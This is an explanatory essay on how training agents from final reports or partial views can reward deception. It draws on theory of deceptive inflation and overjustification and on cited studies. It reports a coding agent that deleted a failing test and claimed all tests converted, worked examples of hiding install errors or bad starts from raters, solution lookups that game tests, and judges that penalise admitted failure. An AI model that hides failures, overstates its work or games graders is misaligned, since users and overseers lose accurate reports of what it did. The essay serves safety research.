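# Rating long agent trajectories through the final summary alone

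## What does a rater see of a long agent task?

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, searching the web and acting on the results. Developers improve agents partly by rating finished tasks and training the model towards whatever earned higher ratings. When a task takes hundreds of steps, the person or model rating it often reads little more than the agent's final message. Training then depends on the rater's impression of the work, which can be wrong.

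*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, describes a coding session of this kind. The agent was removing an "auto-commit" feature from a program and had to convert the program's integration tests, which check that its parts work together, to the remaining "manual-commit" mode. One test was failing, and the agent deleted it. In its private reasoning, it wrote "There's one test that I removed" and added that most of the core functionality was intact. In its closing message to the user, it used the heading "Integration Tests Converted ✅" and reported 16 converted tests in the file from which it had deleted one. Zhang found severe cases of such overselling in just under 2% of the sessions examined from a public collection.

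The trajectory is the full record of a session like this: the agent's messages, its tool calls (requests to run a command, open a file and so on), the results of those calls, and the changes the agent made. The final report is the agent's closing message. A rater is a person or another model that scores or compares the work. A rater can find the deletion among the tool calls in the trajectory, but the final report shows only a tick mark.

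### How ratings become training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its simple form, a person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second network that scores trajectories, so that its scores predict which trajectory people pick. They then adjust the policy, which is how the agent chooses actions, until its trajectories score higher.

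Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how picks relate to value. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical study of raters with a limited view, start from the usual one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

G(A) is the return of trajectory A, which is the total value, by the rater's own standards, of everything that happened across its steps. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, and the positive number β measures how consistently the rater picks the better trajectory. If two trajectories have equal returns, the rater picks each half the time. When β is 1, the rater picks the better trajectory 73% of the time if its return is one unit higher and 95% of the time if it is three units higher. As β approaches zero, the rater's picks approach chance.

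Developers use the rule to find the returns that make the observed picks most probable. Each value of σ corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so with unlimited comparisons the picks determine every return up to a constant shared by all trajectories. Adding a constant to every return does not change which policy is best, so comparisons are enough to identify the best behaviour if the rule holds.

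The rule assumes that the rater has a stable scale of value and makes errors that depend only on how close two trajectories are on that scale. A rater who reliably prefers the longer or more confident of two equally good answers violates this assumption. Lang and colleagues say the assumption is false in practice. They keep it because it is optimistic, and they expect real raters to cause at least as much trouble as their idealised one. The rule also assumes that the rater knows everything that happened, including any deleted test, because G takes the whole trajectory as its input.

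Direct preference optimization is a variant that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its reward is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen earlier copy, and this reward goes through the same sigmoid. The method relies on the same assumption about what the rater knows.

Many agent pipelines use scores instead of pairs. In *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the agent attempts each task several times and each attempt receives a reward. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The update is computed only on text the model wrote, not on tool output. The agent's final report is part of that text, so a single reward for the whole attempt makes both the report's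 wording and the commands before it more or less likely.

### Why the report becomes the main evidence

Length partly explains why a rater may see only the final summary. The GLM-5 team fine-tuned its model on examples of up to 202,752 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, the longest examples are about 150,000 words. That would take about ten hours to read at an ordinary pace, and logs and code take longer to read than prose. Most trajectories are shorter, but a training run needs ratings for a great many of them. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, concludes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that expert review is faithful to what users want and hard to game, but "cannot scale". Having a model do the reading reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities,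 Not Context* (2026), using frontier models to evaluate long trajectories often dominates the cost of training.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task, come back to a report, and use its summary of changes to decide what to inspect. An agent that resumes the job in a later session depends on the same kind of record. The report becomes the primary account of the work, even though it conveys only a fraction of what happened. Yang and colleagues argue that, in training, an evaluator that credits a stated accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work.

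### Annotators, users and judges

How much of the trajectory a rater sees depends on who the rater is. A paid annotator works in an interface designed by the developer or a contractor and sees what it displays. The annotator did not set the task and will not have to live with the result. With time and access, the annotator could open the changed files or run the program, but that costs money.

Users see only what the product shows them. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the web pages the model read to write it. OpenAI's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on that feedback. Users' one advantage over other raters is that they go on to use the work. Yang and colleagues reconstruct a session in which an agent announced that it had repaired a program's database, but the user restarted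 the server and got the same errors.

The Qwen Team has tried to turn such reactions into a training signal. It collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were labelled neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users mostly just move on to the next request. The team also asked the model whether each user's criticism was fair. The model had to answer without much of the evidence, because the team had removed the assistant's reasoning, lengthy tool output and system prompts from the transcripts before the labelling.

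The team then trained the model on these labels with a version of KTO, a relative of direct preference optimization that uses single good or bad labels instead of pairs. The training makes passages that users approved of more likely and passages they rejected less likely, while the model learns to imitate the neutral ones as ordinary text. *The Verification Horizon* reports gains on all five coding benchmarks the team tried. But this training can only penalise what users notice. If the user in the Transluce case had believed the tick mark and asked for something else, the false line would most likely have been labelled neutral, and the model would have learned to imitate it.

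An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, sees whatever its developers put in the prompt or let it open. That can be less than any human rater would see, or much more.

### What laboratories have published about grading

The Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek teams all use tests or fixed rules to grade tasks with checkable results. The GLM-5 team built more than 10,000 software scenarios for this purpose. Tests don't depend on the agent's final report, but they check only the state in which the agent leaves the files, so a repair it looked up online passes as easily as one it worked out. In a review of one Qwen model's training runs, 4.32% of trajectories retrieved an existing solution in some form, and 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of all trajectories. The team responded with a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, including commands, network access and opened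 files, and lowers the reward for suspicious lookups. Averaged over three benchmarks, a model trained without the monitor passed while triggering it in 28.57% of attempts, compared with 0.56% for a model trained with it.

Developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge scores one at a time, to grade work that tests can't check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early account of the method, recommends criteria that a person or model can assess without outside context. Such criteria suit a written answer, but a judge who reads only the answer can't reliably tell whether an agent deleted a test, because the answer may not mention it.

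Research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find, are the clearest published case of grading by the final text. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an agent that can think, call a search tool, cite and answer, using rubric scores for its response. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts the DR Tulu scoring prompt and publishes the adapted version. This prompt gives the judge the question, the agent's response and a single criterion, with supporting evidence if the criterion is factual, but not the agent's searches. The judge returns a whole number from 0 to 4.

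Seeing only the final summary matters less when rating a research agent than a coding agent. A research agent's written answer is the product the user asked for, and a judge with the right evidence can check its facts, though not the agent's account of how it searched. A coding agent's final message describes a product that the message doesn't contain. Some tools don't account for this difference. In the documentation for Osmosis, a service for training agents, the sample code for an LLM judge extracts the agent's last piece of text and grades that.

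Other designs give the judge a selection of evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes SmartSnap, a system that trains the agent to complete its task and capture visual proof that it did. A small judge model then reviews those snapshots instead of the full trajectory, which saves money but lets the agent being judged choose the evidence. For web pages, the Qwen Team gave a judge the source code and screenshots, with a checklist averaging 25.9 items per task. Models trained against judges with this kind of static evidence learned to write increasingly long code, which raised their scores. Training against a judge that used recordings of simulated clicks and typing in the running page did not have this effect.

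A judge with full access to an agent's work may still not check it thoroughly. The Qwen Team used an evaluator agent to judge large programs written from scratch. The evaluator could open every file and run the code, but it often read the code without running anything and passed programs that looked plausible but did not work. The team revised the evaluator's instructions several times. Between the first revision and the fourth, the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four candidate programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, judged by the original projects' own tests.

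Some developers do show the judge the trajectory. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, which concerns agents with large collections of tools, the judge receives a fixed rubric with each trajectory, and small judge models keep the cost down. For tasks without a simple check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with a "generative" one that reasons in words from a rubric, and the model under training itself serves as this reward model. DeepSeek writes that it evaluates "trajectories", but does not make clear whether these include every tool call and result or mainly what the model wrote. For general tasks, *GLM-5* lists rules, reward models that score outcomes, and generative reward models. It warns that the outcome models are easier to exploit, but does not specify what each receives as input.

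Paid annotators are the least documented raters. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes post-training in one sentence of its account of the training process and lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs. Anthropic does not specify in that passage whether the workers compare whole agent runs, the resulting files or closing messages, or how long they have for each. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that "grader awareness" in coding environments increased during training, based on measurements of the model's internal activity.

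## What does training reward when the rater sees only part of the work?

The standard method for training on a rater's choices assumes that the rater knows everything that happened. Lang and colleagues drop only that assumption. Their rater still chooses consistently and cares about the work itself, but has to guess what happened from a limited view. They prove that training on these choices favours the agent whose work looks best to the rater. If another agent would have done better work, then compared with that agent, the favoured one makes the rater overrate its work more, gives up real value while making the rater underrate its work less, or does both.

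### The model

At each step the agent's environment is in some state, which might include the contents of every file and the output of every command. The agent sees the state and chooses an action according to its policy π, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A trajectory s is the sequence of states. Each state has a reward, and the true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards sometimes counting for less. J(π) is the average of G over the trajectories that π produces.

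The rater sees only an observation of each state, given by a function O, and different states can look the same. From the whole sequence of observations, o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each possible trajectory s. The belief matrix B has a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. The probabilities in each row must add up to 1 but are otherwise unrestricted, so the model covers naive raters as well as careful ones.

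The rater values what they see at the average of G, weighted by the probabilities in the matching row. The observed return of a trajectory is therefore

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the trajectories that π produces.

An invented example, loosely based on the deleted test in the Transluce study, shows how these quantities behave. An agent has to repair a failing test and succeeds half the time. When it doesn't succeed, it can leave the test failing or delete it. The rater sees only the output of the last test run. If the output shows a failure, the rater knows that the agent left the test failing. If everything passes, the rater thinks it 75% likely that the agent repaired the test and 25% likely that the agent deleted it.

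| Rater sees | Repaired (G = 10) | Deleted (G = 2) | Left failing (G = 5) | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 8 |
| One test fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A repair and a deletion both have an observed return of 8, although one is worth 10 and the other 2.

### Why training learns the observed return

The rater now picks between trajectories according to how good they look:

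P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)))

With β at 1, a rater who saw everything would prefer leaving the test failing over deleting it 95% of the time, because leaving it has a return three units higher. The rater who sees only the test output prefers the deletion 95% of the time.

The developer doesn't model the limited view. They look for a return function G̃ that explains the picks under the standard rule, with σ(β(G̃(s) − G̃(s′))) equal to the frequency with which the rater prefers s to s′. With unlimited comparisons, the picks again determine every difference in return:

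G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)

G̃ therefore equals G_obs up to a constant, so reinforcement learning on the fitted returns maximizes J_obs (Proposition 4.1 of the paper). More data can't correct the problem, because the result is derived assuming unlimited data.

The reward model must be flexible enough to represent G_obs, the rater's estimate of the return. The true return is a sum of rewards for separate states, but G_obs depends on the whole sequence of observations and may not be such a sum. A reward model that scores whole trajectories can represent G_obs, but one that adds up a score for each state may not be able to. Lang and colleagues set that complication aside.

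### Direct preference optimization

Lang and colleagues extend their result to the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) through inverse preference learning, a more general method that Hejna and Sadigh (2023) developed for control and robotics. Inverse preference learning trains a Q-function, which estimates the return an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. For a fixed policy, the Q-function and the reward determine each other, so a developer can fit the Q-function to the preferences directly.

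Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges to the best policy for whichever reward best fits the preferences. If the raters see only part of the work, that reward is G_obs. They also show that direct preference optimization is the special case of their method in which a whole response counts as a single action and the two responses in each comparison answer the same prompt.

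Direct preference optimization doesn't maximize J_obs alone, however. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, its ideal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

where π₀ is the frozen starting model, r is the reward and λ is the strength of a pull towards the starting model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes the same pull. Putting the observed return in place of r shows one of its effects. If two responses look equally good to the rater, the ratio of their probabilities stays where it was before training. A starting model that wrote a sound answer twice as often as a faulty one that looks just as good would still do so afterwards.

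The two methods can also diverge. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), they match only under an implicit assumption, and when it fails, direct preference optimization optimizes a different objective without any sign in the training loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes further differences when the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the ideal one. The result for direct preference optimization is therefore an idealisation. But these differences don't give the developer any information the rater lacked, because both methods learn from the same picks.

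### Overestimation and underestimation

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes with two quantities:

E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The overestimation error E+ is the amount by which a trajectory looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E− is the amount by which it looks worse. At least one of them is zero for any trajectory. E+(π) and E−(π) are their averages over the trajectories that a policy π produces.

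In the example, a repair has an underestimation error of 2 and a deletion an overestimation error of 6. Four policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair or leave: try a repair, and leave the test failing if that doesn't work | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Repair or delete: try a repair, and delete the test if that doesn't work | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Delete at once | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
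| Leave the test failing without trying | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

"Repair or leave" is truly the best policy, but both policies that delete tests look better.

The paper defines two failures, each relative to a reference policy π_ref. A policy π exhibits deceptive inflation if

E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

It exhibits overjustification if

E−(π) < E−(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

Deceptive inflation requires that the rater overrate the work more and that the policy look better overall. The second condition stands in for the idea that deception serves some purpose other than the truth. Overjustification is less obviously bad, since a rater who underrates the work less is better informed. It is a failure because the policy does worse work in order to inform the rater. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last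 week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps, but goes through the old work in detail for the whole hour. The advisor learns more about what the student did, but the project suffers.

Compared with "repair or leave", the "repair or delete" policy exhibits deceptive inflation but not overjustification, since its underestimation error is the same. "Delete at once" meets both definitions, even though the agent makes no effort to inform anyone, so overjustification covers more than wasteful displays of diligence. Its underestimation error is lower only because it never does the good work that the rater would have underrated. In one of the paper's experiments, a policy that skips installing a package also meets both definitions.

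### The theorem and its proof

Let π* be a policy with the highest possible J, and π_obs a policy with the highest possible J_obs. By Theorem 4.5, if a given state always produces the same observation, π* does not also maximize J_obs, and π_obs does not also maximize J, then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from a single trajectory. If it looks better than it is, E+ equals G_obs − G and E− is zero. If it looks worse, E+ is zero and E− equals G − G_obs. If the rater values it correctly, both are zero. In every case,

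E+(s) − E−(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E+(π) − E−(π)

A policy's apparent value is therefore its true value, plus the average overestimation, minus the average underestimation. Each row of the table above satisfies this equation. Applying it to both policies and subtracting gives

[E+(π_obs) − E+(π*)] + [E−(π*) − E−(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

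Both brackets on the right are positive. By Proposition 4.1, π_obs maximizes J_obs and π* does not. Likewise, π* maximizes J and π_obs does not. The left side is therefore positive, so at least one of its brackets is positive. If the first is positive, π_obs has the higher overestimation error and also looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has the lower underestimation error and is also truly worse, which is overjustification.

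The theorem fails without the condition that π* does not also maximize J_obs. Suppose the rater in the example thinks a passing run is 62.5% likely to hide a deletion. A passing run then looks worth 5, the same as a failing one, and all four policies tie for the highest J_obs. "Repair or delete" is truly worse than "repair or leave" and has a higher overestimation error. But it doesn't look better to the rater, and its underestimation error is no lower, so it meets neither definition.

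Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. They define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs(π) − J(π) and note that

[J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)] ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

A worse policy can be rated above a better one only if the rater's error shifts in its favour by at least the value it gives up. Moving from "repair or leave" to "repair or delete" shifts the error from −1 to 2. That shift of 3 offsets a loss of 1.5 in value and leaves an apparent improvement of 1.5. Li and colleagues let the observation depend on the whole trajectory at once, including the agent's actions, whereas Lang and colleagues build it up state by state. The algebra is the same, so it also applies to a rater who sees a single piece of evidence at the end of a long task. However, Lang and colleagues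 leave out the case in which the agent writes that evidence itself.

### How far the theorem reaches

The assumption of fixed observations fails if, for example, the rater opens a few of the agent's files at random. Suppose a trajectory looks worth 8 half the time and 0 the other half, and the rater compares it with one that always looks worth 0. With β at 1, the rater picks the first about 75% of the time. A developer using the standard rule would infer a difference in return of about 1.1, although the rater's estimates differ by 4 on average. The fitted returns then differ from G_obs, and Proposition 4.1 no longer applies. The second half of the proof still holds, because the equation linking J, J_obs and the two errors is also true for averages over random observations. A policy that looks better than another but is truly worse must therefore exhibit at least one of the two failures relative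 to the other.

The choice of reference policy also matters. In AXRP's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, one of the paper's co-authors explained why they compare an agent with the truly optimal policy. An agent that does nothing leaves people ignorant of many facts, such as the names on page 79 of a phone book, but it would be odd to call that deceptive. Comparing it with an agent that does the task well restricts the definition to what the rater cares about. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out some odd consequences. An agent can leave the rater with false beliefs and not count as deceptive if the optimal policy would mislead them even more. An ordinary agent may also count as deceptive just because it informs the rater less well than an unusually informative optimal policy would. The authors considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but decided that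 this changed the meaning of the definitions too much.

Because the definitions are relative, a high overestimation error doesn't by itself show that training went wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the rater overrates the chosen action because it looks the same as a better one. The choice is still correct, because attempting the better action usually ends badly. In another of their cases, the agent chooses the wrong action even though the rater underrates it. The best action looks the same as a terrible one, so training steers the agent away from both.

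The theorem is about the policy that maximizes J_obs, which real training may never reach. An agent may not find the behavior that would raise its score, and a reward model fitted to limited data has its own errors. Emmons told AXRP that the paper assumes the optimum and doesn't analyse how training might get there. The second half of the proof still applies, because it compares any two policies. For example, if training uses the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, a fully trained policy that differs from that model must have a higher J_obs, since otherwise the starting model would score better once the penalty is counted. If the trained policy's true return has fallen, it must exhibit deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the starting model. This still assumes that the reward model has learned G_obs.

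Lang and colleagues define deception only by the policy's results and the rater's beliefs, so an agent can meet the definition without intending to deceive or representing what the rater thinks. Emmons describes the process as trial and error. Some behaviour happens to give the rater too good an impression, the ratings go up, and training makes the behaviour more common. Whether a policy counts as deceptive can also depend on who is watching. In an example from the interview, a robot opens a refrigerator door and a person concludes that it has cleaned the house. The robot has done nothing devious, but if such conclusions raised its ratings, training would make it open refrigerator doors more often.

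Emmons expects the same trade-off whenever a process maximizes how good people believe the outcome is. The proof supports this, because it uses human feedback only in Proposition 4.1, to explain why training maximizes J_obs. A developer who runs several versions of an agent many times and keeps the one that looks best on average is also maximizing J_obs, without training anything.

### A rater who knows the policy

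Lang and colleagues identify one case in which J_obs equals J for every policy. The rater must know the agent's exact policy and exactly how the environment behaves, and must reason from the observations without error. The rater's belief is then the true probability of each trajectory given what they saw. With all probabilities taken under the policy π,

J_obs(π) = Σ P(o) Σ P(s | o) · G(s) = Σ P(s) · G(s) = J(π)

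where the outer sum in the second expression runs over everything the rater might see. Averaging correct estimates over all possible observations gives back the correct overall average. This holds even if the rater sees nothing at all, because someone who knows the policy can work out its average return without watching.

In the example, a rater who knows that the agent follows "repair or delete" considers a passing run equally likely to be a repair or a deletion, and values it at 6, which is the policy's true return. The rater still underrates every repair by 4 and overrates every deletion by 4, but these errors cancel out. If the same rater knows that the agent follows "repair or leave", a passing run is certainly a repair and the average estimate is 7.5, so the better policy now gets the higher rating.

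Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic because the rater's beliefs would have to change every time the policy did. In training, the rater gives feedback under one set of beliefs, and the policy then changes. A rater who is right about the current agent can therefore still reward a change that makes it worse. Suppose the rater has correctly learned that the agent follows "repair or leave", and so trusts every passing run. A deletion now looks worth 10 to the rater, so switching to "repair or delete" raises the observed return from 7.5 to 10 while the true return falls from 7.5 to 6.

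Emmons and Filan discuss this as an equilibrium problem. Training rewards deception if the rater is trusting, and extra effort to prove innocence if the rater is suspicious. The rater's beliefs end up correct only if training under them produces an agent that matches them. Emmons says he and his coauthors also considered choosing the rater's beliefs strategically, so that training produces a better agent.

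In some environments, no fixed way of choosing works. Lang and colleagues prove this with a case of three outcomes, two of which look the same to the rater. The test-repair example has the same structure. If the rater thinks a passing run is less than 62.5% likely to hide a deletion, deleting the test looks best. If the rater thinks the likelihood is more than 62.5%, leaving the test failing without attempting a repair looks best. At exactly 62.5% every policy ties, so the rater never ranks "repair or leave", the policy they would want, above all the others.

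## When does hiding a failure score better than reporting it?

Lang and colleagues work out the exact answer for a small example in which an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can attempt a risky step openly, attempt it with error messages switched off, or skip it. Training favours switching the messages off if the rater's suspicion of a quiet log is below a threshold. Above that threshold, the agent reports its failures, but the rater also marks down an agent that was right to skip the step, because its log is also quiet.

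### The installation example

The agent first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which is worth 1 to the rater. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p, in which case the rater gains another 10. If it fails, the rater loses 5.

The agent can also discard any error messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to the install command. A successful installation still appears in the log, but a failed one leaves no trace, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. The rater dislikes concealment, so the penalty for a hidden failure is 5 + r, where r is the extra amount for hiding it.

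When a log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the rater therefore sees a probability of p_H that the agent hid a CUDA failure and 1 − p_H that it never tried CUDA.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −4 − r | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
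| Agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |

The last two rows have the same estimate because they have the same log. The estimate is the average of their true returns, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each case is.

### The threshold

If the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent discarded errors. The choice between hiding and reporting therefore depends only on what happens after a failure. A reported failure looks worth −4, so a hidden one looks better when

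1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4

which simplifies to

p_H(5 + r) < 5, or p_H < 5/(5 + r)

A visible error always lowers the agent's score by 5. The penalty for hiding an error can be larger, but the rater applies it only in proportion to how strongly they suspect that the agent hid something.

With r = 1, reporting a failure scores better only if the rater believes that more than 5/6 (about 0.83) of logs with no reported failure contain a hidden one. This threshold falls as the rater's dislike of concealment increases, to 0.5 when r is 5 and 0.2 when r is 20.

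The threshold doesn't depend on p, the probability of success. Compared with reporting, hiding raises the observed return by (1 − p)(5 − p_H(5 + r)) and lowers the true return by (1 − p)r. A more capable agent fails less often, so it gains less from hiding, but it still gains something below the threshold.

Lang and colleagues tested the calculation with a simulated rater. They fitted a reward model to this rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible trajectories, then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. With p and p_H both at 0.5 and r at 1, the resulting agent hid its errors, a case of deceptive inflation. Its overestimation error was 1.5, because half its attempts failed and the rater overrated each hidden failure by 3. To the rater, hiding appeared to return 4.5 on average and reporting 3.5, but the true returns were 3 and 3.5.

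A further set of runs kept p at 0.5 and varied the rater's suspicion and the penalty for hiding a failure. The agent switched from hiding to reporting exactly where the formula predicts. No person or language model took part in these runs, so they confirm the derivation but don't show how suspicious real raters are.

### What suspicion does to an agent that stops

In another run, the rater was very suspicious (p_H = 0.9) and the installation had only a 10% chance of success. Because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.83, the agent hid nothing and attempted the installation with normal logging. It should have installed the drivers and stopped, because an attempt is worth making only if 10p > 5(1 − p), which requires the chance of success, p, to be above one in three.

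The average returns of the three policies show what went wrong:

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | Observed return, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | True return, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | Observed return, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

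Stopping is the best policy, but the suspicious rater ranks it lowest. An agent that stops always leaves a silent log, and the rater takes most silent logs for hidden failures, so they underrate its work by 5.4. An agent that attempts the installation openly is rated accurately, even though nine attempts in ten fail, because the rater can see that it isn't hiding anything. It gives up 3.5 in true return for that accurate rating, which makes this a case of overjustification.

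A different level of suspicion would not have rescued the agent that stops. Lang and colleagues show that hiding always looks better than stopping, by

p(10 + p_H(5 + r))

which is positive whenever the installation has any chance of success. If a hidden attempt fails, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped. If it succeeds, the rater sees a success. Hiding therefore can't look worse than stopping and sometimes looks much better. Greater suspicion actually widens the gap, because the agent that stops leaves a suspicious log every time and the agent that hides leaves one only when it fails.

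Suspicion still helps somewhat here. With p at 0.1 and p_H at 0.5, training would favour hiding, with a true return of −3.4. Raising p_H to 0.9 increases the true return to −2.5, still well below the 1 that the agent would earn by stopping.

Rating is harder if the agent faces both easy and difficult installations and the log doesn't show which is which, because the rater has to be equally suspicious of all of them. With r at 1 and p_H below 0.83, training favours hiding failures on both kinds of task. With p_H above 0.83, it favours reporting failures on both, but also attempting installations that the agent should leave alone.

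### Hiding bad luck

The agent in the installation example hides the result of its own attempt, while in another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent hides a bad starting state that it didn't cause. Each episode starts at random in a bad, good or neutral state. From the bad state, the agent can move to the neutral state either directly or through the good state. From the good state, it always moves to the neutral state. The rater recognises the neutral state but can't tell the good and bad states apart.

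Suppose the bad state is worth −10, the good state 2 and the neutral state 0. After a bad start, the agent should pass through the good state, for a total of −8 instead of −10. But only an episode with a bad start can spend two steps in states the rater can't tell apart, so taking this route shows the rater that the start was bad. The direct route looks the same as a good start. A rater who thinks a good and a bad start equally likely values the direct route at −4, which is higher than −8. Training then favours the direct route, even though it is actually worth 2 less. With the same beliefs, this happens whenever the bad state is worth less than −2.

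This can happen even when the rater isn't naive. Suppose bad starts are twice as common as good ones, and the rater has correctly learned that the agent always takes the direct route. The rater then thinks a bad start is two-thirds likely and values what they see at −6. They would give −8 to an agent that revealed its bad start, so hiding it still scores better.

A coding agent might face a similar choice if it takes over a project with tests that already fail. Running the full test suite would help it catch its own mistakes, but the output would also show the old failures. If raters mark down any run that ends with failing tests, training can favour skipping the tests.

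### From a log to a final report

The same calculation applies to a final report that leaves things out. The hidden error becomes a failed step that the report doesn't mention. The rater's suspicion, p_H, becomes how likely they think it is, given the omission, that the agent tried the step and failed. The penalty of 5 becomes how much lower the rater scores an admitted failure than a step they know the agent never tried.

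The agent in the example has to decide whether to discard error messages before it knows whether the installation will fail, but it writes its final report afterwards. This difference in timing doesn't change the threshold, because discarding errors affects the log only when the installation fails.

According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the economists Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that people who can prove any true claim will disclose all their evidence. Those with the best news disclose it, which makes silence look worse, so those with the next best news disclose theirs, and so on. Later work, starting with Dye in 1985, found that this process breaks down if people may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. An agent that never tried to install CUDA similarly can't prove it by writing "I did not attempt CUDA" in its report, because an agent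 that had tried and failed could write the same thing.

People also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could disclose private information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. An annotator who never learns what a report left out gets no such feedback, so their p_H may well stay too low.

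LLM judges may be worse at noticing omissions than false statements. To test this, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies by either removing a fact or adding or altering one. They gave judges the consultation transcript along with each note. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was removed, where chance would be 50%. Physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to LLM judges.

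These judges missed most omissions in the medical notes even though they had the full transcript. Medical notes differ from agent reports, but a judge who sees only the final report has less information. If the judge doesn't notice that a step is missing, the agent loses no points for leaving it out, just as if p_H were zero.

LLM judges also give agents worse scores for admitting failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service tasks in which a database shows whether the agent did what the customer needed. Some agents that failed claimed success in their closing message, while others admitted that they couldn't do the task. A judge deciding whether the task was completed should treat these failures alike. But when an admitted failure was paired with a false claim of success, the judges scored the admission as the more likely failure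 in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs, across five judges and five ways of prompting them. For three of the judges, Advani also compared runs containing phrases that admit failure with runs containing phrases that claim completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher for the admissions, whatever the true outcome.

The wording of the closing message can't explain all of this, because the preference persisted when Advani removed that message from what the judges saw. In a preliminary test of wording alone, rewriting admissions of failure as confident claims of completion changed the judges' verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, although the agents' work was the same. The rewritten messages made false claims rather than omitting the failure, so the test is evidence about the penalty for admitting failure, not about how judges treat an omission.

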